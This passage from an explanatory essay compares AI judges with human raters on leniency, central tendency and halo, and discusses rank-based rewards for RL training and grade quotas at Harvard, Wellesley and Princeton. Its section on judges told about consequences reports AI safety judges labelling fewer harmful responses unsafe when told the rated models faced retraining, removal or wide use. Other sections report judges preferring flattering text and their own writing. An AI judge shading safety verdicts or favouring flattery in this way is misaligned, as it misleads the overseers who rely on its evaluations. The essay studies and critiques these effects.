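The largest of the four, *LLM Judges as Raters* by Veerendra Kumar Sunkavalli, audits essay scoring. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and decision rules before collecting data. Twelve models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Alibaba scored 977 practice essays for ENEM, a Brazilian national exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Eleven of them also scored 1,400 English essays from ASAP, a public collection in which two trained raters scored each essay. Each judge scored each of its essays three times.

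The most lenient judge on the ENEM essays, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 30 points above the human scores. The strictest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 points below them, and the other ten were also stricter than the humans. The human scores came from websites that mark practice essays, so they are an uncertain standard, but the 219-point gap between the judges doesn't depend on them. On the English essays, the two trained raters' averages differed by at most 1% of the scale, while the strictest and most lenient judges' averages differed by 15% to 33%.

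A new version of a model can grade much more strictly or leniently than the old one. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 lowered the average ENEM score by 133 points, and replacing Amazon's Nova Lite with Nova 2 Lite raised it by 125.

Even so, the choice of rater affected the AI judges' scores less than it affects managers' ratings. The essays accounted for 57% of the variation in ENEM scores, the judges' general strictness for 17%, and their disagreements about particular essays for 14%. In the studies of managers, the raters' tendencies accounted for more than half of the variation in ratings. The comparison favors the AI judges because Sunkavalli chose essays that covered a wide range of quality, and because judges can agree about an essay without being right.

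Two of Sunkavalli's hypotheses failed. The first was that correcting for strictness would change which judges agreed best with humans, but it produced no convincing change. The second was that new versions of a judge would change in strictness while agreeing with humans as well as before, but agreement changed in four of five cases.

*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) compared nine models with human raters of hate speech, placing the models on a Rasch scale already set from human ratings. The raters answered ten questions about each social media comment, such as whether it was insulting or called for violence. On 70 comments, each with more than 200 human ratings, all nine models flagged hateful content more readily than the median human. In a wider group of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to flag it less readily (a correlation of 0.52).

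On other tasks, AI judges are too generous. In *Using Large Language Models to Assess Teachers' Pedagogical Content Knowledge* (2025), a language model gave full credit more readily than human raters did. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), judges evaluating feedback on 366 faulty student programs recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), the leniency rate on "near-agreement" items ranged from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 100% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Leniency therefore varies with the task and the model.

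### Central tendency and halo

*Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, 2026) examines whether AI models show central tendency when scoring a medical test. Patients draw a clock showing ten past eleven, and clinicians score the drawing from 0 (unrecognisable) to 5 (accurate) to screen for cognitive impairment. The researchers chose 597 drawings, about 100 for each score, and had four general-purpose models score them. For comparison, they trained image models on human scores of other drawings.

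All four general-purpose models underused the ends of the scale. GPT-5 gave a 0 to only 35% of the drawings with a human score of 0, and a 5 to only 22% of those with a human score of 5. An error at either end of the scale can only be towards the middle, so some of this is unavoidable. But GPT-5 also made more errors towards the middle than the best trained image model (34.0% against 25.6%). It showed the same pattern on drawings from Thailand.

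At the top of the scale, GPT-5 apparently couldn't tell the best drawings from the next-best. It gave a 5 to only 22 drawings whose correct score was 5, but to 26 whose correct score was 4. Zhang and colleagues cite those 26 as evidence that GPT-5 did use the top score, and argue that it could distinguish the drawings that deserved extreme scores but underused those scores. If so, it would still have given more 5s to the best drawings than to the next-best. The argument works better at the bottom of the scale, where GPT-5 gave a 0 to 34 of the 97 worst drawings and to only 2 of the next-worst.

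Giving GPT-5 a set of 30 scored examples raised its accuracy from 22% to 52% on the best drawings, but only from 35% to 41% on the worst. The researchers also removed medical terms from the instructions, in case these were making the model cautious, and accuracy on the best drawings fell to 5%.

The essay audit found that judges compressed the scale on only some tasks. On average, they scored the weakest fifth of ENEM essays 62 points above the human scores and the strongest fifth 216 points below. These figures exaggerate the compression, because essays with very high human scores often had a generous marker, so even a fair second marker would tend to score them lower. For the English essays, Sunkavalli avoided this problem by sorting the essays by one rater's scores and comparing the judges' scores with the other rater's. The judges compressed the scale on two of the four sets, did not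 compress it on a third, and stretched it on the fourth, a set of long narratives.

In Sunkavalli's audit, AI judges showed less halo than trained raters when both scored the same qualities on two ASAP essay sets. To measure halo, the audit takes the part of each sub-score that the Rasch model doesn't predict and checks whether these parts rise and fall together. The judges' median correlation was 0.19 on one set, where the human figures were 0.36 and 0.47, and 0.37 on the other, where the human figures were 0.53 and 0.59. The judges seemed to show more halo in another comparison, with an average correlation of 0.26 on ENEM against 0.15 for the trained raters on ASAP, but the essays and scoring rules were different.

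Sunkavalli ran this check only after seeing the first result, and considers the question unresolved. In a separate test, asking for each sub-score in its own request roughly halved the halo, from 0.31 to 0.16. This suggests that sub-scores influence each other when a judge gives them together, much as neighbouring items on an appraisal form do when a manager fills it in.

### Difficulties that humans and AI judges share, and those they don't

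AI and human judges can agree about quality yet find different pieces of work hard to judge. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues had 17 small open models rate 1,600 news summaries from 1 to 5 on four qualities. Eight people had already rated the same summaries. The two panels' quality estimates had a correlation of 0.37, which rose to 0.69 when the researchers kept only the three expert raters and the models with at least 7 billion parameters.

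Cong and colleagues then measured how far each summary's ratings on each quality fell from the Rasch model's predictions. A large gap means that a panel found the summary hard to judge on that quality. The correlation between the human and AI panels' difficulties was 0.09, and it was the same for the experts and larger models. The AI judges had more trouble than people checking a summary's facts against the article, and less trouble judging its coherence.

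The AI panel's quality estimates were more reliable than the human panel's, at 0.95 against 0.86. Much of this difference comes from the AI panel having more raters. By the standard formula for adding raters, the human panel would reach about 0.93 if it also had 17 members.

*Rating the Raters* found that models didn't use the five possible answers as an orderly scale on the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide, so a higher answer didn't reliably mean a more hateful comment. Human raters had similar trouble, and the dataset's creators had reduced these questions to two answers each.

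Question order also affected the models. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed it, most models became less likely to flag comments, but the change was statistically clear only for the four least capable models. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of giving the next higher answer fell by almost half.

### Causes that follow from the mathematics

AI judges and human graders can produce similar patterns of scores for different reasons. In some cases, the same equation applies to any evaluator, human or AI. In others, experiments have found that people and models respond in the same way. In the remaining cases, only the scores are similar.

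Three causes of lost discriminating power are mathematically the same for human graders and AI judges. Reliability falls when the work being graded becomes more alike, and a low maximum score or too few steps on the scale creates ties.

Pulling uncertain scores towards the average also matches mathematically, at least for models that developers train directly on human scores. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) explains that essay-scoring models often learn by minimising the squared difference between their scores and human scores. The best score by this rule is the average human score for essays that look the same to the model. It follows that:

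variance of human scores = variance of the model's scores + average variance the model can't predict

If a model can predict 64% of the variance in human scores, the standard deviation of its scores is √0.64, or 80%, of the human one. Golman and Bhatia's manager also had a reliability of 0.64, so the standard deviation of the manager's best estimates is 80% of that of employees' true competence.

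Most AI judges learn to predict text and often report the score they rate most likely, which can compress scores even more. If a judge assigns every good essay a 55% chance of being a 4 and a 45% chance of being a 5, it will give them all a 4. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) found a similar effect when models answered survey questions as different people would. The most accurate model, trained on real survey answers, kept only half of the spread in human responses.

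*Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (2025) also provides some behavioural evidence. It tested models on estimating lengths, locations, distances and durations. The capable models' behaviour was consistent with Bayesian estimation, which pulls uncertain estimates towards what is typical. But uncertainty alone doesn't easily explain the essay set on which judges stretched the scale. A better test would follow Kusterer and Sliwka's study, in which supervisors compressed ratings less after seeing four pages of work than after seeing one. An AI judge that compresses scores because it is uncertain should also compress them less when it sees more of the work.

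### Causes that need something to gain

Teachers who want good evaluations, managers who want to avoid arguments and schools that compete for pupils benefit from giving high scores. An AI judge doesn't have to work with the people it scores, and J1's training reward gave no advantage to high scores. The resemblance between AI judges and human graders is therefore mostly superficial where these incentives are concerned.

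Companies, however, can share schools' interest in lenient grading. A developer that publishes scores for its own models could choose a lenient judge. Economic theories of grade inflation in schools would then apply, as long as readers couldn't tell whether high scores came from good work or easy marking. The judges in the essay audit differed enough in leniency to make such a choice worthwhile, though that doesn't show that developers do this. A lenient judge also wouldn't help a developer on a public benchmark where the same judge scores every company's models.

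Some leniency that looks like kindness comes from how a developer sets up the scoring. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) describes an AI examiner that questioned students by chat and updated their grades after each turn. It gave the top grade too often. When the researchers had the same model, GPT-5.2, regrade each complete conversation from scratch, they found that the leniency came from the turn-by-turn method. The original grader apparently gave students too much credit for answers prompted by detailed follow-up questions.

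AI judges can also appear to favour their own writing. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), language models gave their own feedback higher scores than human experts did, and gave teaching assistants' feedback lower scores than the experts did. A likely reason is that models prefer text they find predictable, which includes their own writing but can also include someone else's.

### Judges told what their scores will be used for

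Managers give higher ratings when the ratings decide pay or promotion. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, tested for a similar effect in three AI judges, Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The judges labelled the same 1,520 responses safe or unsafe under four sets of instructions. The first set mentioned no consequences, and each of the others added a short notice about what would happen to the models that wrote the responses.

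The table covers two safety benchmarks and shows the change in the share of responses that the judges called unsafe. Each figure averages the paper's full results for three judges and four types of response.

| Consequence in the notice | HarmBench (percentage points) | WildGuard (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Low scores lead to retraining | −3.2 | −1.1 |
| Low scores lead to permanent removal | −2.0 | −0.7 |
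| High scores lead to use by millions of people | −2.8 | +0.4 |

The judges became somewhat more lenient on HarmBench but changed little overall on WildGuard. The largest single shift was in DeepSeek-R1, which called 33.1% of subtly harmful responses unsafe when it was given no notice and 23.3% when it was told that high scores would lead to wide use.

Gupta and colleagues count 58 of 72 comparisons as lenient, including those with no change. Their full results for the two safety benchmarks put that count at 56, with judges becoming more lenient in 46 comparisons and not changing in 10. Judges became stricter in the other 16. In six of the 10 unchanged comparisons, the judge had called no responses unsafe to begin with, so its rate of unsafe verdicts couldn't fall. Most comparisons still shifted towards leniency, but they are not independent, because they reuse the same judges and responses.

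The researchers expected the promise of wide use to make judges stricter, and they call the opposite result a paradox. But a manager who cares about an employee will raise a rating to win them a promotion as well as to prevent their dismissal, so the model of managers' ratings in the previous section predicts leniency in both cases. It also predicts more leniency when more is at stake, but permanent removal had a smaller effect than retraining, even though it is worse.

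The experiment also had no control notice of similar length about something irrelevant, so it can't separate the effect of the consequences from the effect of adding any text marked as important.

The judges were most easily swayed on the subtly harmful responses, where the average share they called unsafe fell from about 38% to 35%. If judged harm follows a normal distribution, this is a shift of roughly 0.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.25 for people whose ratings had consequences. The judges' measured behaviour therefore resembles that of people, but only weakly, and it may have a different cause.

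Gupta and colleagues searched DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning for signs that it had considered the consequences and found none in 4,560 judgements. The search used a fixed list of words and phrases, so it could have missed other wording. A count of zero is also surprising, since the list included common words such as "consequence" and "production".

### Training to be agreeable

Companies train language models to be helpful and pleasant, which might make them lenient judges. But the user who asks for a judgement is usually not the author of the work, so training a model to please users may make it a stricter judge when the user seems to want that.

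Several experiments support this. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), which shares its main title with the paper on programming feedback, told six judges to be strict or lenient. Strict instructions lowered scores by 0.75 points on Korean essays and 0.61 on summaries, while lenient ones changed them by less than 0.1. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) gave judges false hints about whether an AI agent had done well. On four of five datasets, hints of failure overturned more correct verdicts than hints of success did (53% against 14% on one of them).

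Other results, however, show that AI judges respond to hints but don't consistently lean towards approval. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), judges saw example verdicts before assessing answers to questions about videos. When most of the examples were acceptances, the judges' acceptance rate was 20 to 30 percentage points higher than that of human raters, but when most were rejections, it stayed close to the human rate.

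AI judges seem to favor agreeable answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that language models preferred the sycophantic version of a response about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Since the human raters showed no clear preference, the models probably did not simply copy the bias from people like them. This bias is different from leniency, because a judge that prefers flattery ranks some answers wrongly but can still spread its scores widely.

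Zhang and colleagues suggest that models learned from human raters, through preference training, to avoid extreme scores. They didn't test this, and the indirect evidence is mostly against it. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, one model family lost about half the spread in its survey answers after general post-training. Nearly all of the loss came when the model learned to imitate example answers, and later preference training restored a little of the spread. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that base models, which have had no post-training, predicted human behaviour better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison.

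In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025), further training raised models' ratings of their own agreeableness and concern for others by an average of 0.88 points. But *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) found that models with this kind of training tended to score essays lower than human raters did, as did most judges in the audit. For now, the idea that AI judges inherit leniency from human raters or from agreeableness training is based only on appearances.

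Researchers could test how further training affects a model's scoring by having its base and finished versions score the same essays. Base models often fail to write a usable rating, but the questionnaire study avoided this problem by reading the probability each model gave to every numbered answer. If the finished version gave higher or more tightly bunched scores, its further training would be the likely cause.

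## Scoring work by its rank among other work

Teachers, managers and AI judges differ in how generously they score, so the order of their scores is often more reliable than their absolute values. One remedy is to use only each item's rank among other items. Harvard's grading proposal does this for honours, and GRPO does something similar every time it updates a policy model.

### Percentile rank at Harvard

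In place of GPA, Harvard's Subcommittee on Grading would average a student's percentile ranks across courses. In a course with n students:

percentile rank = (r − 1) / (n − 1)

Here r is the student's position counting up from the lowest grade, so the bottom student scores 0 and the top student scores 1. Students with the same grade share the average of their positions, so two students tied for fifth and sixth place each have r = 5.5.

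The subcommittee gives the example of a 100-student course in which everyone gets an A or an A-minus. If 20 students get an A, the other 80 fill positions 1 to 80. Each of them has r = 40.5 and a percentile rank of 39.5/99, or about the 40th percentile. If 70 students get an A, an A-minus falls to about the 15th percentile. The same arithmetic gives the value of an A:

| Students who get an A | Percentile of an A | Percentile of an A-minus |
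|---|---|---|
| 20 of 100 | 90th | 40th |
| 70 of 100 | 65th | 15th |
| 100 of 100 | 50th | – |

The ranks in a course always average 0.5, so an instructor can't raise a whole class's standing by giving more A's.

For students who graduated in 2025, average percentile rank correlated with GPA at about 0.94. The two measures differed most clearly at the top, where many students tied on GPA but not on percentile rank. The subcommittee expects the change to reduce noise, but neither finding shows that it would, since noise can also break ties. Two students with straight A's can have different average ranks only because one took courses where fewer classmates got A's, which may reflect harder courses or stricter graders.

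The subcommittee also considered z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a grade is above the course average, and the difference between a grade and the course average. These measures and percentile rank correlated with each other at 0.98 to 0.99, so comparing students within each course matters much more than which formula is used. The subcommittee chose percentile rank partly because it is easy to understand.

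None of these formulas can separate students who earn the same letter grade in a course, so the subcommittee would let instructors submit raw scores as well. A 99 and a 94 may both earn an A, but the 99 would rank higher. In the course with 70 A's, those students would range from the 30th percentile to the 100th instead of all sharing the 65th. The faculty motion in Harvard College's *Revisions to Proposal for Updating Grading Policies* (2026) keeps raw scores optional and sets a start date of fall 2027.

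### Johnson's adjustment for classmates

Percentile rank treats every class as equally strong. A student in the middle of an advanced physics class gets the same 0.5 as a student in the middle of an introductory one. In 1997 the statistician Valen Johnson, then at Duke University, proposed an adjustment that takes account of both the course and the classmates. It assumes that:

performance in a course = student's ability + random variation

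Each course has its own threshold for each grade. The method estimates every student's ability and every course's thresholds together, using all the grades on record. It works much like the graded response model described earlier, with courses in place of raters.

Suppose two students each get a B+, the middle grade in both courses. In their other courses, the first student's classmates mostly get A's and the second student's mostly get B's. Under Johnson's method, a B+ counts as harder to earn in the first course, so the first student gets a higher estimate.

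The adjustment depends on students taking courses in common. If physics students and music students never shared a class, even indirectly through other courses, their grades would give no basis for comparing the two groups. The adjustment also assumes that the same kind of ability matters in every course, which is doubtful for a gifted musician who struggles with physics. If everyone in a course gets an A, those grades still provide almost no information about who did best.

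### How GRPO grades on a curve

GRPO's advantage is a z-score within a group of responses to one prompt. Dividing by the standard deviation can make two very different groups look identical:

| Scores | Standard deviation | GRPO advantages | Advantages without the division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 9, 9, 8 | 0.43 | 0.58 three times, −1.73 | 0.25 three times, −0.75 |
| 9, 9, 9, 1 | 3.46 | 0.58 three times, −1.73 | 2 three times, −6 |

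A one-point fluctuation therefore counts as much as an eight-point failure. With only two responses, the advantages are always +1 and −1 unless the scores tie, so they indicate only which response scored higher.

### Removing or changing the division

The last column shows the advantages under Dr. GRPO, which omits the division. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), which introduced Dr. GRPO, gives a different reason for omitting it, that dividing changes how much each question counts.

 

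With answers marked right or wrong and a success rate of p, Bay and Yearick show that Dr. GRPO raises p itself, while GRPO raises 2 arcsin √p. GRPO therefore gives a small improvement in p this weight:

weight = 1 / √(p(1 − p))

GRPO's weight is 2 when half the answers are right and about 10 when 99% or 1% are. The same small improvement therefore counts about five times as much at either extreme as at the midpoint, while Dr. GRPO weights it equally at every success rate.

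*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) makes the opposite complaint, that GRPO gives too little weight to the extremes. Both complaints are right given their different goals. A prompt with a 99% success rate produces an update one fifth as strong as a prompt with a 50% success rate under GRPO, and one twenty-fifth as strong under Dr. GRPO. GRPO's one fifth is too much for a developer who wants the highest average success rate, but too little for one who wants every kind of user to have equal influence.

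The personalised method replaces the group's mean and standard deviation with historical figures for users with similar preferences. If past scores averaged 7 with a standard deviation of 2, scores of 9, 9, 9 and 8 would get advantages of 1, 1, 1 and 0.5, while scores of 9, 9, 9 and 1 would get 1, 1, 1 and −3. The two groups no longer get the same advantages, and every score in a group can be above the historical average.

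When right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, the standard deviation is never above 0.5, so no longer dividing by it also makes the advantages smaller. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that advantages shrink almost threefold when one response in a group of eight is right, and by up to about ten times in groups of 64 to 128.

*GOPO* (2026) goes the other way and discards the gaps between scores altogether. With G responses, ranked from 1 for the best:

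advantage = 2 − 4 × (rank − 1) / (G − 1)

GOPO gives four responses advantages of 2, 0.67, −0.67 and −2, whether they scored 9, 8, 7 and 6 or 9, 8, 7 and 1. *G3PO* (2026) repeats the argument for using ranks, which is that reward models learn from preferences, so the order of their scores deserves more trust than the gaps between them. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), GOPO learned faster than GRPO on tasks without checkable answers, and its lead grew when the reward model was noisier. But GOPO gives a near-tie the same full-sized advantages as a large difference, so it doesn't solve the problem of scores wobbling by a point.

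### Win rates from pairwise comparisons

Another approach is to collect new comparisons instead of reworking old scores. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator this way in *Pref-GRPO*. In score-based training, reward models had given similar images nearly equal scores, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation had enlarged the gaps. The scores had kept rising while the images became unnaturally dark or oversaturated.

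Their method generates eight images for each prompt and has a preference model compare every pair. An image's reward is its win rate:

win rate = comparisons won / (G − 1)

The win rates then go into the usual GRPO formula. If the comparisons put all the images in a consistent order, the win rate is the same as Harvard's percentile rank.

The researchers also trained a version that turned the original reward model's scores into win rates without making any new comparisons. The table shows results on two tests of how well images match their prompts.

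| Reward | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 61.30 | 62.92 |
| Reward model's scores | 63.62 | 67.28 |
| The same scores turned into win rates | 64.32 | 68.13 |
| New pairwise comparisons | 69.46 | 70.53 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that switching to relative rewards does the most to stabilise training, and converting the scores did reduce the drift towards dark images. On UniGenBench, however, the conversion accounts for only 0.70 of the 5.84 points between the second row and the last. The other 5.14 points came with the new comparisons, which a different model made, so the experiment can't separate the effect of comparing images in pairs from the effect of a better judge.

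Win rates don't stop GRPO from enlarging noise either. If eight images were equally good and the preference model chose between them at random, some would still win more often than others, and GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation would turn those differences into full-sized advantages. Pairwise rewards help when the comparisons are more accurate than the scores. They can also work despite some errors. When the researchers reversed 10% of the outcomes at random, the UniGenBench result fell only to 67.92.

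Comparing every pair takes more computing. The time spent on rewards rose from 3 to 7 seconds per training step with eight images per prompt, and from 5 to 22 seconds with 16.

A judge can also rank a whole group at once. When a judge in *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) ranked all the correct responses to a prompt together, the variance of its rewards across repeated runs fell from 0.026 to 0.016. The rewards became more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate.

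### Tournaments

A tournament needs fewer comparisons than comparing every pair. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used one to train AI agents for open-ended tasks such as planning trips. When a judge scored the agents' work one piece at a time, scores within a group could fall in a range as narrow as 0.8 to 0.9. In one example from the paper, repeated scores for the same piece varied about as much as scores for different pieces.

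They tried five formats and settled on a seeded knockout:

1. The policy model writes one response by choosing the most likely token at each step, and writes the others with some randomness.
2. The judge compares the first response with each of the others, which gives a provisional ranking.
3. The responses enter a knockout bracket, with the strongest paired against the weakest.
4. The final ranking depends on how far each response got. Average scores from earlier matches separate those that went out in the same round.
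5. The reward is 1 − rank / (N − 1), where the best response has rank 0. The program then applies the GRPO formula.

The reward in step 5 is again Harvard's percentile rank, counted from the top. The judge compares each pair in both orders to cancel any preference for the response that comes first.

With eight responses, the knockout takes 14 comparisons, and comparing every pair takes 28. In travel planning, agents trained with the knockout beat a reference answer 32.5% of the time, compared with 32.9% for agents trained by comparing every pair. Comparing every response only with the first one takes seven comparisons, but agents trained that way beat the reference answer 27.8% of the time.

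The main results used 16 responses per group for travel and writing, and eight for research reports:

| Training | Travel planning (win rate) | Research reports (win rate) | Writing (average score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 16.4% | 16.7% | 72.17 |
| GRPO with individual scores | 16.4% | 25.2% | 73.60 |
| Seeded knockout | 41.8% | 64.3% | 80.30 |

These gains are large, but ranking may not explain all of them. The tournament judge also received the agent's reasoning and tool use, while the judge for ordinary GRPO received only the final answer. One of the two models that judged the travel and research results had also been the judge during training. Zhang and colleagues did find that the AI evaluations agreed with human ones 73.9% of the time.

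### Rank among a reference model's responses

Ranking responses within their own group hides improvement in the whole group. A developer can avoid this by comparing each response with a fixed set of responses from a reference model, usually the policy model before reinforcement learning.

Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *InfAlign*, generate 100 reference responses for each training prompt and score them with a reward model. A new response then gets this reward:

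reward = (reference responses beaten + ½ × ties) / 100

A reward of 0.8 means the same thing for every prompt, unlike an ordinary reward-model score of 0.8. With 100 reference responses, there is a 95% chance that every estimated reward for a prompt is within about 0.14 of its true value. The policy model then trains on these rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from the reference model.

When a larger reward model judged the results, this method did better than earlier ones on helpfulness and harmlessness for the same amount of change, and about equally well on summarising. It performed similarly to GRPO.

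The researchers can also reshape the reward to suit how people will use the model. If users will generate four responses and keep the best, the method replaces a reward u with e^(10u). Raising u from 0.9 to 1 then adds 55 times as much reward as raising it from 0.5 to 0.6, so training concentrates on excellent responses. This raised best-of-four win rates by up to 3% on helpfulness and 8% on summarising, compared with the best earlier method.

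Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, use the same kind of reward to learn from stored responses. In theory, the ideal policy model gives each response this probability:

new probability = reference probability × e^(reward/β) / Z

The constant β sets how far the policy model may move from the reference model, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Estimating Z from ordinary scores is impractical because a few very high scores dominate it. The researchers calculate that it would take about 10^40 samples with normally distributed scores and β = 0.1. If the reward is instead the share of reference responses that a response matches or beats, the rewards for the reference model's responses are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and Z is exactly β(e^(1/β) − 1).

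The method scores a few reference responses for each prompt, computes the rewards of the stored responses, and trains the policy model to match the formula. With β = 0.1, the target makes a response at the very top ten times as likely as before and a median response one-fifteenth as likely. It raises the probability of any response above about the 77th percentile, so two good responses to the same prompt can both become more likely, while methods that learn from pairs may make one of them less likely.

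With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this method won 50.6% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length, after training on one dataset and 49.8% after training on another. The next-best method won 49.2% and 47.0%. With a Mistral model, the method led by only 0.4 points on the first dataset and did not lead on the second. On programming problems, the Llama model's solutions passed 32.7% of tests on average, compared with 30.2% for the best alternative.

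For these chat results, one reference response per prompt was enough on the first dataset and three were enough on the second. With only one, the reward can only be 0 or 1. Matrenok and colleagues explain that stored responses from a stronger model score near or above the top of the reference range, so more reference responses add little precision.

A fixed reference set brings back the ceiling that affects ordinary grades. If training raised the policy model's average score by two of the reference model's standard deviations, half its responses would beat at least 97.7% of the reference responses, so they would all fall in the top 2.3% of the scale. Generating new reference responses from the improved model would spread the rewards out again, but rewards from before and after the change would not be comparable.

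### What rank leaves out

Converting scores to ranks can't separate pieces of work that received the same score. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) counted such ties within groups of eight responses scored with rubrics, and found that 20.6% of pairs were tied on science questions and 5.8% on medical questions. Harvard's raw scores and the new comparisons in *Pref-GRPO* can break ties because they add information.

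Rank within a group also doesn't measure how good the group is. Win rates in a group always average one half, so training on them can't raise their average, as Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*. A developer who tracked only that average would see a flat line whether the policy model was improving or getting worse. Likewise, if every student in a course learned twice as much as the year before, their percentile ranks would still average 0.5.

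A rank depends on the rest of the group as well as on the work itself. Suppose a response is better than 70% of what the policy model usually writes. Ranked against three other responses chosen at random, it has a 34% chance of coming first and a 3% chance of coming last. Its percentile rank averages 0.7 in groups of any size, but the standard deviation falls from 0.26 in groups of four to 0.12 in groups of 16. A student's rank in a small seminar can likewise vary a lot with who else enrolls.

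Grading on a curve also gives students a reason not to help each other, since a classmate's gain can lower their own rank. Gao and colleagues prove that GRPO has a similar effect when a response's reward depends on the rest of its group. For example, a developer might add a bonus for giving different answers. If a group contains two equally good responses that differ, both get the bonus, the group mean rises by the same amount, and both advantages are zero. Two copies of one good answer also get advantages of zero, so GRPO doesn't reward the different answers any more than the identical ones.

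The researchers tested this by training a 9-billion-parameter model to reproduce the range of human answers to opinion questions, with two responses per question. Under GRPO, the model collapsed onto the majority answer, and its squared error rose from 0.20 to 0.49. Their alternative, Team-GRPO, rewards each response for what it adds to the group's score, and reduced the error to 0.08.

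## Limiting how many items may get the top score

Ranks can't separate pieces of work that all received the top score, so a quota limits how many can receive it. A quota is one kind of forced distribution, a rule that fixes or caps the share of items at particular scores. Harvard's faculty has approved a quota on A's, and the US government has begun limiting high ratings for its employees.

### When a quota adds information

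If a teacher gives all 100 essays in a course an A, the grades have a score entropy of zero. If the school allows only 20 A's and the other 80 essays get an A-minus, the entropy rises to 0.72 bits, whether the teacher gives the A's to the 20 best essays or to 20 chosen at random.

How many of the A's go to the 20 best essays depends on the reliability of the teacher's judgement. These figures assume that quality and error are both normally distributed:

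| Reliability | Share of A's that go to the 20 best essays |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 0.8 | 74% |
| 0.5 | 57% |
| 0.2 | 41% |
| 0 | 20% |

The grades become less reliable as the essays become more alike. If all 100 are equally good, the quota still produces 20 A's and 80 A-minuses by chance, which is less accurate than giving every essay the same grade. Anyone who reads the grades will wrongly conclude that the 20 essays with A's are better.

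If 20 essays may get the top grade, the teacher only needs to rank essays accurately near the cutoff. They can fill the quota correctly without being able to put the ten best in order. But even if they easily tell excellent essays from poor ones, they may have no basis for choosing between the 20th and the 21st.

A quota is therefore most useful when evaluators know which work is better but have a reason not to report it. A teacher who fears losing students to more lenient colleagues can grade strictly if those colleagues must do the same. A quota helps little when evaluators can't see differences in quality, and it does harm when the work is equally good.

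### Wellesley and Princeton

Wellesley was one of two American colleges that adopted limits in 2004. It limited the average grade rather than the number of A's, so the average in courses with more than ten students could not exceed a B+, or 3.33. Harvard's Subcommittee on Grading points out that this lets instructors give more A's by lowering other students' grades. Raising one student from a B+ to an A adds 0.67 points to the class total, and lowering two others from a B+ to a B subtracts the same amount.

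*The Effects of an Anti-Grade-Inflation Policy at Wellesley College* (Butcher, McEwan and Weerapana, 2014) compares departments that had graded above the limit, mostly in the humanities and social sciences, with economics and the sciences, which had not. Both groups experienced the same college-wide changes, so a difference that appeared between them after 2004 probably came from the policy.

Instructors in the affected departments complied with the limit by spreading out grades at the top. Those departments then lost enrolments and majors, students rated their professors lower, and gaps in grades between racial groups widened. The limit had little effect on who received the highest honours.

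The loss of students shows how hard it is for only some departments to grade strictly, even under a college-wide rule. The wider spread of grades is weaker evidence of success, because the new differences in grades may not have matched differences in quality.

Princeton's faculty approved its policy 156 to 84, according to Princeton University's *Faculty approves proposals to establish grading standard*. The policy set a target of 35% for grades in the A range, including A-minuses. The university monitored each department's average over several years, so departments could give more high grades in some courses than in others. Harvard's subcommittee argues that this left nobody clearly responsible for meeting the target.

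Princeton dropped the policy in 2014. The Daily Princetonian (2026) reports that a committee had found that the targets worked as a de facto quota and made the campus more competitive. The same newspaper reported in *While other schools weigh grading reforms, Princeton remains silent* (2026) that the university had taken no new action by September 2026.

### Harvard's cap on A's

Harvard's rule applies to each course separately:

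maximum number of A's = 20% of enrolment + 4

Harvard Faculty of Arts and Sciences' *The Grading System* says the rule begins in the 2027–28 academic year and does not limit A-minuses. Only undergraduates count towards enrolment. A revision in March 2026 added students taking the course pass/fail to that count, because instructors would otherwise have had trouble estimating their quota early in the term.

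Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Faculty Approve a Cap on A Grades* reports that the faculty passed the cap by 458 votes to 201. In a separate vote, they approved the use of percentile rank for honours by 498 to 157. In a student association survey in February, 85% of respondents opposed the cap. The college will review the policy after three years.

A course can avoid the cap only by replacing letter grades with "satisfactory" and "unsatisfactory", and it then doesn't count towards honours. The subcommittee rejected a looser version that would have let exempt courses keep letter grades. That version would have let students fill their transcripts with uncapped A's and save their effort for one or two capped courses. The faculty also voted 364 to 292 against a "satisfactory-plus" grade for students who do especially well in courses without letter grades.

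Without a binding rule, the share of A's at Harvard fell by seven percentage points in one semester, to 53%, after Claybaugh's report of October 2025. But Harvard Magazine's *Faculty Postpone Vote on Grade Inflation Reforms* quotes Claybaugh as saying that course evaluations "plummeted" for instructors who had graded more strictly. Those instructors worried about their enrolments, and the untenured ones about their jobs. This supports the argument for a shared rule, though the evidence covers only one semester.

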